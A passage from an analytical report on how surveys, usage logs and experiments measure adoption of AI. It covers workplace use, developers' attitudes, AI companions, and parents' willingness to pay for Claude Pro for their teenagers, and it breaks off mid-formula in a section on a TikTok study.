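Surveys of workers also give different results. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* surveyed NORC's AmeriSpeak panel in June 2025 and found that 21% of adults used generative AI professionally. Among people with jobs, the figure was between 27% and 29%. When NORC asked members of the same panel how often they used "AI" at their workplace, 42% in April and 51% in August said at least occasionally. The broader term and the "occasional" option probably account for much of the difference.

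Usage and payment records avoid these wording problems but have narrower coverage. The Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, sorts samples of conversations with the company's Claude models by type of work. Like other company logs, it cannot show what share of workers use AI. Payment records identify firms that buy AI but miss employees who use free accounts.

### Trust and job fears

Workers have taken up AI without trusting it much. In NORC's November 2025 poll, 5% of adults had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some. Among those who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust, compared with 20% of people who never used it.

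Fears about jobs depend on whose jobs people are asked about. In the Brookings survey, only 11% of respondents expected AI to increase job opportunities in their field over the next five years. But *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees expected AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5% over three years, while the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed in four countries expected a 0.7% cut. Employees who do not expect to lose their own jobs have less reason to resist the tools, even if they worry about the labour market as a whole. These employees may be wrong, since executives make the hiring decisions.

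### Software developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey that covers use and attitudes. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), and from Tech.co's *Survey*.

| Share of respondents who… | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | – |
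| view AI tools favourably | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| view them unfavourably | – | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | – |

Between 2023 and 2025, use of AI tools rose by 35 points while favourable opinion fell by 17. A forecast based on the trend in opinion would have wrongly predicted a fall in use. Opinion may have fallen partly because late adopters were more doubtful than early ones.

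The favourable share rose only two points in 2026, which Stack Overflow presents as a recovery, and the unfavourable share also rose slightly. Changes this small could easily come from the sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey through Stack Overflow's own channels. The question about use changed in 2026, so the table has no figure for use that year.

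The apparent recovery in trust, from 31% to 87% in Stack Overflow's own comparison, may reflect a change in the answer options. In 2026, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which a sceptic who checks all AI output could also have chosen. Another 16% trusted AI only for low-risk tasks, 12% did not trust it for most tasks, and only 7% trusted it with important work decisions.

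The new answers specify the circumstances, and they match what developers do better than general favourability did, as Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would predict. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

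Job fears do not seem to explain why AI tools have become less popular, at least among people learning to program. The share of learners who viewed the tools favourably fell from 72% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, but the share worried about AI replacing jobs stayed at 15%. The share with moderate or high trust in AI's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%, though a new neutral option may account for part of that drop. Disappointment with the output therefore fits the learners' answers better than job fears do. Professional developers may be growing more anxious, since Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, reports growing distrust over how AI may affect their jobs.

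Of the respondents who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day. Among daily users of AI, 71% are favourable towards it, compared with 62% of all respondents. As with chatbots, it is unclear whether use leads to favourable views or favourable views lead to use. At work, developers whose employers require AI may also get used to it.

### Chosen, encouraged, required and hidden use

When a company buys AI licences, the purchase reveals the company's preference, but its employees may be delighted, indifferent or opposed. Gallup's figures suggest that employers have recently adopted AI faster than their staff. Between February and August 2026, the share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 49%, while the share using AI at work rose from 50% to 53%. The share using it at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32%. Some of the recent growth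 therefore comes from existing users turning to AI more often, which could be because employers are supplying better tools or pushing staff harder to use them.

Many employees do not use AI frequently even though their employer has integrated it. If 49% work where the employer has integrated AI and 32% of all employees use it frequently, at least 17% are in this group, which is more than a third of the employees in those organisations. Some of them may not have a licence, since an employer may have bought AI for only one department, so the figure does not show how many licences go unused. To measure that waste, a company would need to compare the licences it pays for with the accounts its staff use.

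At least 4% of employees in August, and at least 9% in February, used AI at work without being able to say that their organisation had integrated it. Some of them did not know whether it had. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that one in five employees were unsure. Others had brought their own tools, perhaps with a manager's approval.

In organisations that have adopted AI, only 36% of employees strongly agree that their manager supports its use. Those employees are 1.7 times as likely to use AI at least a few times a week. Gallup calls manager support the strongest driver of adoption, but the survey could show the same pattern if managers encouraged AI mainly where it suits the work.

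Some employers expect all staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that he expected this of them and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI could not do the work. At a company with such a policy, an employee who dislikes AI still has good reason to use it every day, and usage records do not show whether she likes it. General surveys seldom help, because a question about whether a manager supports AI does not show whether an employee could refuse to use it. The pressure can also be informal. Stack Overflow found that 79% of developers who were learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and remarked that "everybody is being asked to get onboard or get left behind".

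Hidden use biases the figures in the other direction. Allen cites workplace surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found appreciable AI use without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, since executives now report such high rates of adoption. That argument works for the executives' survey, but use that firms don't see or don't report could still explain part of the shortfall in the Census figures.

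### An experiment on being seen to use AI

Employees might hide their use because a rule forbids it, or because they fear looking less capable, as the Chicago students apparently did. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested the second explanation. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After choosing a category, the workers saw a recommendation from an AI model that they knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch or keep their own.

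Each worker earned $10 and had a chance of being rehired at double the rate, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist. Almog randomly chose a third of the workers to have the specialist see only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI.

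Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of all images when their switches were private and on 26.2% when they were visible. Among images where the workers and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose switches were visible were no more careful about which advice they rejected than those whose switches were private. Almog got nearly the same drop in accuracy by randomly cancelling some of the private group's switches.

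He explains the result with a simple model. Suppose the AI is right with probability *κ* and a worker is confident in her own answer with probability *p*. To be as accurate as possible, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for switching, she will switch only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. Almog later asked rehired workers to score one another, with pay that depended on picking accurate partners. They took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI and added about one for each point of accuracy. A worker who expected that penalty would have *λ* = 0.36, so with *κ* = 0.85 she would keep any answer she was more than 49% sure of.

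Almog thinks workers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. Before finishing, they chose one strength to include in their public feedback. When they expected the feedback to show whether they relied on AI more than average, the share choosing confidence in their judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8%. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good records did not reduce the effect. He argues it would be larger in ordinary jobs, where evaluators look at more than accuracy.

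Workers may have followed the AI less because they wanted to hide their first mistakes. The visible number was a count of changed answers, so it exposed those mistakes as well as their reliance on AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for help before trying the task leaves no such record. The choice of feedback is some evidence against this explanation, since workers worried about exposing mistakes might have wanted to emphasise their skill, and the share who did so fell. But the instructions had reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which could have made them worry about appearing too reliant on it. The effect was also modest, as workers still followed the AI more often than not when it disagreed with them, even with someone watching.

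In the model, an employer who rewards AI use makes *λ* negative, so workers follow the AI even when their own answer is more likely to be right, and accuracy falls again. Almog tested only the case in which workers expected a penalty. If the model also holds for rewards, a company that monitors and praises AI use will record more use than is good for its work.

### Lasting adoption or compliance

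Firms' stated intentions have been a good guide to their adoption of AI so far. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to be using AI within six months, and Allen notes that the rate at the end of June was in line with this. In the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* put expected use six months later at 22%. Kent Applied's table shows actual rates of 19.5% to 21.8% from May to July. These are totals, so firms that adopted AI without planning to may have offset others that abandoned their plans. Still, firms' intentions were a much better guide to adoption than developers' general opinion of AI.

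That success is weak evidence of whether workers would keep the tools if they had a choice, but the time they spend using them is one clue. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Such light use would be easy to give up. But about a third of developers who use AI every day spend at least four hours a day with it, and their work would probably change a good deal if they stopped.

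Better evidence would come from whether workers keep using a tool when they no longer have to. They probably value it if their use continues after a mandate ends, or falls little once their employer stops monitoring it. They also probably value it if they pay for it themselves or continue using it in a new job. If they used it only to comply, their use should drop quickly.

People without a boss can be compared with employees, who may be required to use AI. In the Census data, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees use AI, slightly more than the 21.1% of firms with five to nine, and in the smallest firms the owner who buys the tool is often the person who uses it. Freelancers and other people working alone made up 10.5% of respondents to the 2026 developer survey. Clients may press them to use AI, but no manager tracks whether they do. Stack Overflow releases individual answers, so researchers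 could check whether these developers use AI as much as employees of large companies do, and whether they like it more.

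## AI companions: survey answers and conversation records

No employer requires its staff to have an AI companion, so companion use is more clearly a choice than AI use at work. It is also harder to count, because surveys use the word "companion" for at least three different things.

A companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, offers characters that people talk to as friends, partners or figures from fiction. People can get emotional support from a general chatbot, for instance by using ChatGPT to talk through a quarrel. Whether someone has a friend-like or romantic relationship with an AI depends on the bond they feel, whichever product they use. For example, a man may discuss his divorce with ChatGPT every night and still regard it as a search engine, and a teenager may open Character.AI only to act out an adventure story.

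*Living with AI Companions* (2026) first asked Character.AI users to choose one main purpose from companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. Many had several, so the next round of the survey had users rate each purpose separately. Because people use companion apps for different purposes, the number of users can't be treated as the number of people who have an AI companion.

### How the definition changes the adoption rate

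According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet are "AI companion users". The survey screened about 4,000 members of an online panel in May. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, which ranged from romantic chat to amusement. Two thirds of the "companion users" had used AI to amuse themselves, and some may have qualified on that basis alone.

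Pew asked about narrower purposes in February. The table compares Pew's results with Elon's figures for companion users, which are multiplied by 27% to give shares of all internet users.

| What counts as use | Gottfried and colleagues (all adults) | Elon University (internet users) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of Elon's seven purposes | – | 27% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 18% |
| Emotional support or advice (Elon: discussing feelings) | 10% | 9% |
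| Considering AI a friend | – | 8% |
| Companionship (Elon: when feeling lonely) | 4% | 5% |
| Using Character.AI | 3% | 2% |
| Romantic chat | – | 2% |

On similar questions, the two surveys' results differ by about one percentage point, except on entertainment. The gap between Elon's 27% and Pew's 4% therefore comes almost entirely from their different definitions.

Wording also affected answers within Elon's sample. When the survey asked companion users whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. A second question, reported in the full results (Rainie and Husser, 2026), offered three descriptions of the relationship. Only 17% said AI had become "somewhat like a friend or confidante", and 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

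Wording alone cannot explain some high figures. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* describes a poll of 507 adults for George Mason University in December 2025, in which 53.6% said they used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots for any purpose. Unless Pew's figure is much too low, the George Mason sample must have contained an unusually high share of chatbot users.

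Estimates of AI romance vary the most. The Wheatley Institute, a family research centre at Brigham Young University, found that nearly one in five adults had chatted with an AI romantic partner, according to Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines*. The dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute found that 16% had interacted with AI as a romantic companion. Elon's figure is about 2% of internet users, and roughly 4% of those aged 18 to 44. Elon asked only about the past six months, whereas someone who had flirted with a chatbot once, at any time, could truthfully tell Match and Kinsey that they had "interacted". Gizmodo's *Is everyone really dating AI chatbots* similarly notes that respondents decide for themselves what such words mean.

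### Teenagers and young adults

The best-known figure for teenagers comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology. It called companion use "mainstream teen behavior". According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey questioned 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". ChatGPT and Claude counted if teenagers used them this way. A presentation by Robb, who co-wrote the survey, shows that the questionnaire excluded homework helpers but gave chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" as an example of companion use.

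The headline rate also falls when only frequent use is counted. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* lists 72% of teens as having ever used a companion, 52% as using one at least a few times a month, and 13% as using one daily. Counting only social use lowers the rate too. Nightingale's *One third of American teens use AI chatbots for 'social interaction'* gives a figure of 33% for teens who used companions for social interaction and relationships, and 46% for those who saw them as a tool or program.

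Pew's more recent figures for teenagers are much lower. Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support or advice* (2026) also reports Pew's finding that 16% use AI for casual conversation. Neither Pew question mentioned "companions" or covered everything in Common Sense Media's definition.

Common Sense Media's newer survey, from March 2026, asked 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 about AI in general. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 86% used AI and that 37% of those users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is about 32% of all the children surveyed, well above Pew's 12%, but it includes children who had done so only once.

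The largest recent survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion had such a friendship too.

### What people think of AI friendship

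Americans are more likely to think that chatbots hurt lonely users than that they help them. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, and 39% said hurt, 19% said help, and 27% were not sure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Opinion on stress was closer, at 29% to 22%.

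Adults under 30 were the most negative about chatbots' effect on loneliness, with 49% saying they hurt and 23% saying they help. They are also the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five did so, twice the share of all adults. Pew's question about loneliness was about other people, so a young adult may use a chatbot for support and still think that chatbots harm lonely people.

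Even people who use AI for personal matters have reservations. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they at least sometimes felt better after talking to AI. But 59% would rather talk to friends and family, while 11% preferred AI, and a majority expected AI to increase social isolation. If they could no longer discuss personal matters with AI, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. In most countries, the young people in Gallup's survey were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, although almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated theirs highly, compared with 12% of the Poles.

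These surveys provide less evidence about approval of AI romance, but secrecy is a clue. Leodex's *Half of Young Adults Hide AI Romantic Companion Use From Partners* describes people in committed relationships, who may hide their use as much from fear of a partner's jealousy as from general stigma.

### What conversation records show

AI companies can measure personal use from conversation records, without surveying users. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and outside economists used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) counted conversations rather than messages. It classed 2.9% of them as emotional or personal, including coaching and advice, and less than 0.5% as companionship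 or role-play.

Those percentages are small, but they are percentages of an enormous total. In mid-2025 about 700 million people a week were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages, so the weekly number about relationships and personal reflection was:

18 billion × 0.019 = 342 million

The number of people who sent these messages depends on how many each person sent. If each sent five a week, there were 68 million senders, or about a tenth of all users. If each sent 50, there were nearly 7 million.

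The same arithmetic shows why a low share of messages does not contradict a higher share in a survey. If everyone sends the same number of messages, then:

share of messages = share of people × share of their messages

Pew found that 8% of chatbot users sought companionship. If they devoted one message in 20 to it, companionship would make up 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of all messages. The share would be the same if only 0.5% of users sought companionship but devoted 80% of their messages to it. The company figures therefore don't show whether companionship is a common, occasional use or a rare, absorbing one, which matters a great deal for judging whether companions are becoming ordinary.

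OpenAI's and Anthropic's records also leave out dedicated apps such as Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. Pew's 3% corresponds to about 8 million American adults who ever use Character.AI. General chatbots still seem to account for most personal use by adults. When Rainie and Husser asked companion users which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI.

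### People who donated their chat histories

To find out whether people describe their personal use accurately, researchers need survey answers and conversation records from the same people. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses both from 52 American adults, who donated 140,834 messages sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The study covered personal questions and advice rather than companionship, and it excluded messages in which people only described their feelings or used the chatbot as a journal.

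The researchers distinguished eight roles that a user can give a chatbot. In four "oracle" roles, the user asks it to supply a judgement, a decision, an interpretation or a personal message. In the other four, the user asks for help working the matter out. A user who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" treats the chatbot as a decision-maker, while one who asks for ways to identify fitness goals treats it as a strategist.

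Participants said which roles they used and ranked them by frequency. They then downloaded their chat histories and uploaded them to a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each message. The tool showed them the results, and they sent the researchers the labels and totals but not the conversations.

Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, while random guesses among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers. People were especially likely to underreport oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, that person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. Across the group, asking the chatbot to decide was the most common role in the records but third in people's own accounts. Asking it to lay out different perspectives was second to last in the records but second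 in their accounts.

Some of the mismatch may come from classification error, since the two human annotators agreed with Gemini's labels on only about 72% and 74% of test messages. Participants may also have understood the roles differently from the researchers. After seeing the results, 92% of participants agreed that the report accurately reflected their use, but this is weak confirmation because few people count their own prompts.

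The sample was also narrow. Of the 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified as regular personal users with long enough chat histories, and 87 of them did not finish the study. Anyone with embarrassing conversations had good reason to drop out, and Cheng and colleagues note that stigma discourages people from sharing their chats.

There is much less evidence of this kind about companionship itself. *RealCompanion* (2026) compares companion transcripts with self-descriptions for only ten people. Just 3.4% of their messages depended on anything said earlier. A survey that asked about an ongoing relationship might not have revealed this.

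Conversation records also have limits. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked 187,093 conversations to their users' answers on a depression questionnaire, and warns that users' language may predict symptoms too weakly to justify clinical screening. A company can count the conversations about sadness in its logs, but it may not be able to tell reliably which users are depressed.

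### Hidden demand or inflated counts

Survey results may range so widely because people are embarrassed by their companion use and conceal it, as the Chicago students apparently concealed their use of AI for coursework. Another plausible explanation is that broad questions count people who have nothing resembling a companion.

There is some evidence of concealment. Some people hide AI romance from their partners, and 39% of the companion users in Elon's online survey had told AI things they would not tell other people. But they admitted this in the survey, where no partner or friend would see the answer, so people who hide something from those close to them may still tell a pollster.

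The figures for Character.AI also leave limited room for hidden use of the app. If half of its American adult users had denied using it, the true number would be about 16 million rather than 8 million. That would equal four fifths of the app's monthly users worldwide, which is hard to believe because the app has many users abroad. The comparison is rough, since "ever use" includes people who skip some months.

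Many participants in the donation study probably had not noticed how often they asked a chatbot what to do. They misreported their use in ways that made them look better, as they might have if they were hiding it. But about two thirds expressed surprise at their results, and people who had knowingly hidden their use would not usually be surprised.

The evidence for inflated counts is stronger. Nearly half of the companion users in Elon's survey called AI just a tool, as did almost the same share of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey. Careless answers also inflate counts of rare behaviour. Suppose 2% of people chat with an AI romantic partner, and 5% of everyone else ticks "yes" by mistake or as a joke. The survey will then report 2 + 0.05 × 98 = 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. This risk is greatest among young volunteers in opt-in polls. Pew found that 12% of opt-in respondents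 under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Broad definitions therefore probably explain most of the gap between the headline figures, though stigma may still make people less likely to say yes to narrow questions about romance. For a forecaster, Pew's 4% for companionship is a better starting point than Elon's 27% or Common Sense Media's 72%, but the true figure could be somewhat higher than 4%.

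### Whether companions will become ordinary

Emotional support from general chatbots is the most likely of the three to become ordinary. It requires no new product, and a fifth of adults under 30 already use it despite their low opinion of chatbots as a remedy for loneliness. In the donated histories, the number of oracle-style requests per person more than doubled each year. This rate probably overstates growth in the wider population, because Cheng and colleagues recruited only people who were still regular users. Rising use also doesn't mean that people approve of their habits, since 23 of the 52 participants said they used AI more than they would like.

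The evidence of demand for dedicated companion apps and AI relationships is weaker. Few adults use the apps, the romance figures are unreliable, and many people who confide in a chatbot would not miss it. Loneliness could increase demand, but the evidence on cause is unclear. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. A forecaster would learn more from a narrow question repeated every year, such as whether someone has used a chatbot for company in the past week, than from another survey with a new definition of "companion".

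For minors, the outcome also depends on who controls access. Character.AI, which Robb describes as teenagers' most popular companion platform, banned open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, after lawsuits alleged links to teenage suicides. The ban was a company decision rather than a law, and nobody could have predicted it from trends in teenage use.

Legislators have also begun to set limits. Common Sense Media (2025) backed a bill to ban companions for minors. California's governor vetoed such a bill that October but signed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break.

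Rules against using an AI product do not always stop people from using it. Anthropic's terms require users of Claude to be at least 18, yet Axios lists Claude among the general chatbots that teenagers were using as companions. Restrictions on dedicated companion apps may also push some teenagers towards general chatbots, and surveys about "companion apps" would then no longer count them.

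## Parents who buy AI for their children and favour a ban

Parents also control teenagers' access to AI by paying for subscriptions and setting rules at home, and OpenAI requires their consent before anyone under 18 uses ChatGPT. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports that 56% of American parents of school-age children want schools to block students' use of AI completely, and another quarter want less of it. Yet 54% of teenagers in an autumn 2025 Pew survey used AI for schoolwork (Fortune, 2026).

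Parents' support for limits depends on what they are asked. *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (National Parents Union, 2026), a report from an advocacy group, says that parents do not want bans, but its evidence is that only 1% want no screen time for learning, which is about screens rather than AI. On AI itself, the parents polled split 46% to 41% over whether it helps or hurts. *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (Holquist, 2026) found that parents expect schools to teach responsible use and also worry about AI's effect on learning. For some parents, AI is part of a larger complaint, and the parent advocates interviewed in *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (Klein, 2026) also want limits on screen time and YouTube in class.

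These polls do not show whether the parents who want a ban are the same ones whose children use AI. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) asked the same people about both. Alex Imas also worked on the survey of Chicago students' AI use.

The researchers recruited parents of 13- to 18-year-olds through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to join studies. The main experiment, in spring 2025, had 993 American parents, and a second, nearly identical one had 999 parents from the United States, Britain and Canada. In the main experiment, 94.5% of parents used AI tools, and the same share said their teenager did. Both rates are far higher than the rate of chatbot use Pew found among middle-aged Americans a year later, so the experiment largely missed families who avoid AI.

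### How the payment mechanism rewards honest bids

The researchers wanted to know the most each parent would pay for a three-month subscription, worth $60, to Claude Pro, the paid version of Anthropic's chatbot, for their teenager's schoolwork. Parents lose nothing by exaggerating when an ordinary survey asks about price, so the researchers used a method that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The parent names the largest amount she would give up for the subscription, and a computer draws a random cash bonus. She gets the subscription if her bid is higher than the bonus, and the cash otherwise.

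Suppose a mother values the subscription at exactly $25. The table shows what she would receive from three possible bids, with invented bonuses.

| Bonus drawn | She bids $25 | She bids $40 | She bids $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Subscription | Subscription | Subscription |
| $20 | Subscription | Subscription | $20 (she loses $5) |
| $30 | $30 | Subscription (she loses $5) | $30 |
| $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

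If she bids too high, she may end up with a subscription when she would have preferred the cash, and if she bids too low, the reverse may happen. An honest bid is never worse than any other, because her bid affects which prize she gets but not the size of the bonus.

The mechanism gave parents no reason to lie, but it also gave them little reason to think hard about their bids, because the researchers carried out the bids of only one parent in 100. If every bonus up to $60 was equally likely, bidding $40 instead of $25 would change the outcome in a quarter of draws, at an average cost of $7.50 in those draws. With the one-in-100 chance included, the expected loss is about two cents.

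The bidding procedure is also difficult to understand. The earlier working paper, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 49.9% of parents correctly answered a question about how a higher bid would affect their chance of getting the subscription. The researchers excluded the rest. They also could not ensure that the teenager used the prize, and since Anthropic sold no gift subscriptions, winners received $60 and a link to the website. The bids are better evidence of demand than ordinary survey answers, but weaker than sales.

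### How demand rises with peer use

Each parent made four bids, one for each of four scenarios in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers promised to apply the bid for the scenario closest to the real figure, which they estimated from parents' reports. On average, bids rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use. Between the lowest and highest scenarios the increase was:

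6 × $1.83 = $10.98

A straight line fitted to the bids rises from about $17 to about $28, or by more than 60%. Even $28 is less than half the price of the subscription, so the average parent would not have bought it at full price. Most of the families could already use a free version, so the bids measure what parents would pay for a better one.

Parents who see four scenarios side by side may guess that the researchers expect four different bids. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each of 186 parents saw only one scenario. The average bid was $17.98 when 20% of peers used AI and $26.02 when 80% did, a rise of 45%. The original design may have exaggerated the effect somewhat, but most of it remained when parents saw only one scenario.

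Parents might also bid more because they take popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told 674 other parents either that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI or that about 80% did. Parents who heard the higher figure rated Claude Pro 0.18 points better on a ten-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and were about as likely as the rest to favour a ban. This makes the fear of falling behind a more plausible explanation.

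That fear may be stronger in richer families. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) found that richer American parents also encourage their teenagers to use AI more. If teenagers mostly compete with others from similar homes, the pressure to keep up will be greatest where use is already high.

### What information about harm changed

Before bidding, all parents in the main experiment read that AI improves students' performance on writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which high school students who had used GPT later scored nearly 20% lower on a quantitative reasoning test taken without it.

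| | Read about benefits only | Also read about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief about AI's effect on thinking skills | Improves them | Harms them |
| Average bid | $22.88 | $22.52 |
| Would prefer that no student used AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning changed parents' beliefs and raised support for a ban by 13 points, but it left their bids almost unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the change in bids runs from a fall of $2.55 to a rise of $1.83, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely.

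In the main experiment, 458 parents (46%) favoured a ban and also allowed AI at home. They made up about nine in ten of the parents who favoured a ban.

The researchers asked these parents to explain their choices. About 20% gave reasons that the researchers classed as social pressure, the largest category. One wrote, "We let him use AI so he can keep up with his peers." But the category also included parents who just thought a teenager should know how to use something so common. Another 13% allowed only limited use, and 11% said they could not or did not control what their child did. The bids are stronger evidence of peer pressure than these explanations.

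### Why a parent can want both

The two-by-two table below uses invented numbers to show how one mother might rate the possible outcomes for her son. If he is the only student using AI, he gains 3 points from getting better grades than his classmates. If he is the only one without it, he loses 4. If everyone or no one uses it, nobody gains an advantage. At first she believes that using AI also adds 1 point to what he learns. After reading about the field experiment, she believes it takes away 2 points.

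| | Other students use AI | Other students do not |
|---|---|---|
| Her son uses AI | +1 before the warning, −2 after | +4 before, +1 after |
| Her son does not | −4 | 0 |

Before the warning, she prefers a school where everyone uses AI (+1) to one where nobody does (0), so she opposes a ban. Afterwards she prefers the school without AI, since 0 is better than −2. But both before and after the warning, her son is better off using AI whatever the other students do. If the others use it after the warning, for example, he gets −2 by using it too and −4 by not using it. The families are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off using AI but all of them would prefer a school where nobody did.

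The table explains why she would still let her son use AI, but not why her bid would stay the same. When others use AI, his gain from using it falls from 5 points (+1 compared with −4) to 2 points (−2 compared with −4), so she should be willing to pay less. The working paper's formal model allows for an offsetting effect. If AI erodes everyone's skills, and a child's skills are worth more among skilled classmates, then losing some skill harms the child less. Bids would stay level only if the two effects were about equal, which would be quite a coincidence. Parents may instead have thought that a paid version would do little extra harm to a child who already used a free one.

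Other versions of the experiment suggest that warnings can reduce demand. In the second experiment, which left out the message about benefits, the warning cut the average bid by $4.22, or about 19%. It cut bids by about $2 when 20% of peers used AI and about $6 when 80% did, which fits poorly with the theory that peer pressure overrides concern about harm. The journal article adds an experiment with a stronger warning, based on a report covering many studies. This warning also lowered bids, although they still rose steeply with peer use. Bids in the main experiment therefore seem to have stayed the same because the warning was mild and came with good news. Parents often hear about AI in that form, but a run of alarming studies could reduce what they are willing to pay.

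The figures for a ban also have a weakness because no money depended on the answer. Parents who had just read that AI harms reasoning may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that support for a ban did not change when they varied the figure for peer use, which suggests that parents were not simply trying to please them. But a warning about harm hints at the "right" answer about a ban much more strongly than a peer-use figure does.

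### The TikTok and Instagram experiment

An earlier experiment put a price on removing a product for everyone. In summer 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, recruited American college students through a company that runs student surveys. The final sample had 371 TikTok users, 336 students who did not use TikTok and 235 Instagram users.

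The researchers offered students various sums to leave their account for four weeks. Students first responded assuming that other students would stay on the platform, and then assuming that all participating students at their university had also received offers to leave. Finally, the researchers asked each student to choose between leaving everyone's accounts active and deactivating those of all participants, including their own. One student would decide for the whole campus, and the researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so choosing deactivation would not leave friends worse off.

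| Average value of four weeks' access to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| If other participating students are also paid to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with all participants leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would have needed a payment of $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because others do but would prefer that nobody had it.

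Their definition compares two ways of valuing a product. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's wellbeing if she uses it while a share *X* of others do, *u*(0, *X*) her wellbeing if she does not, and *p* the price. Set her wellbeing when nobody uses it, *u*(0, 0), at zero. Then:

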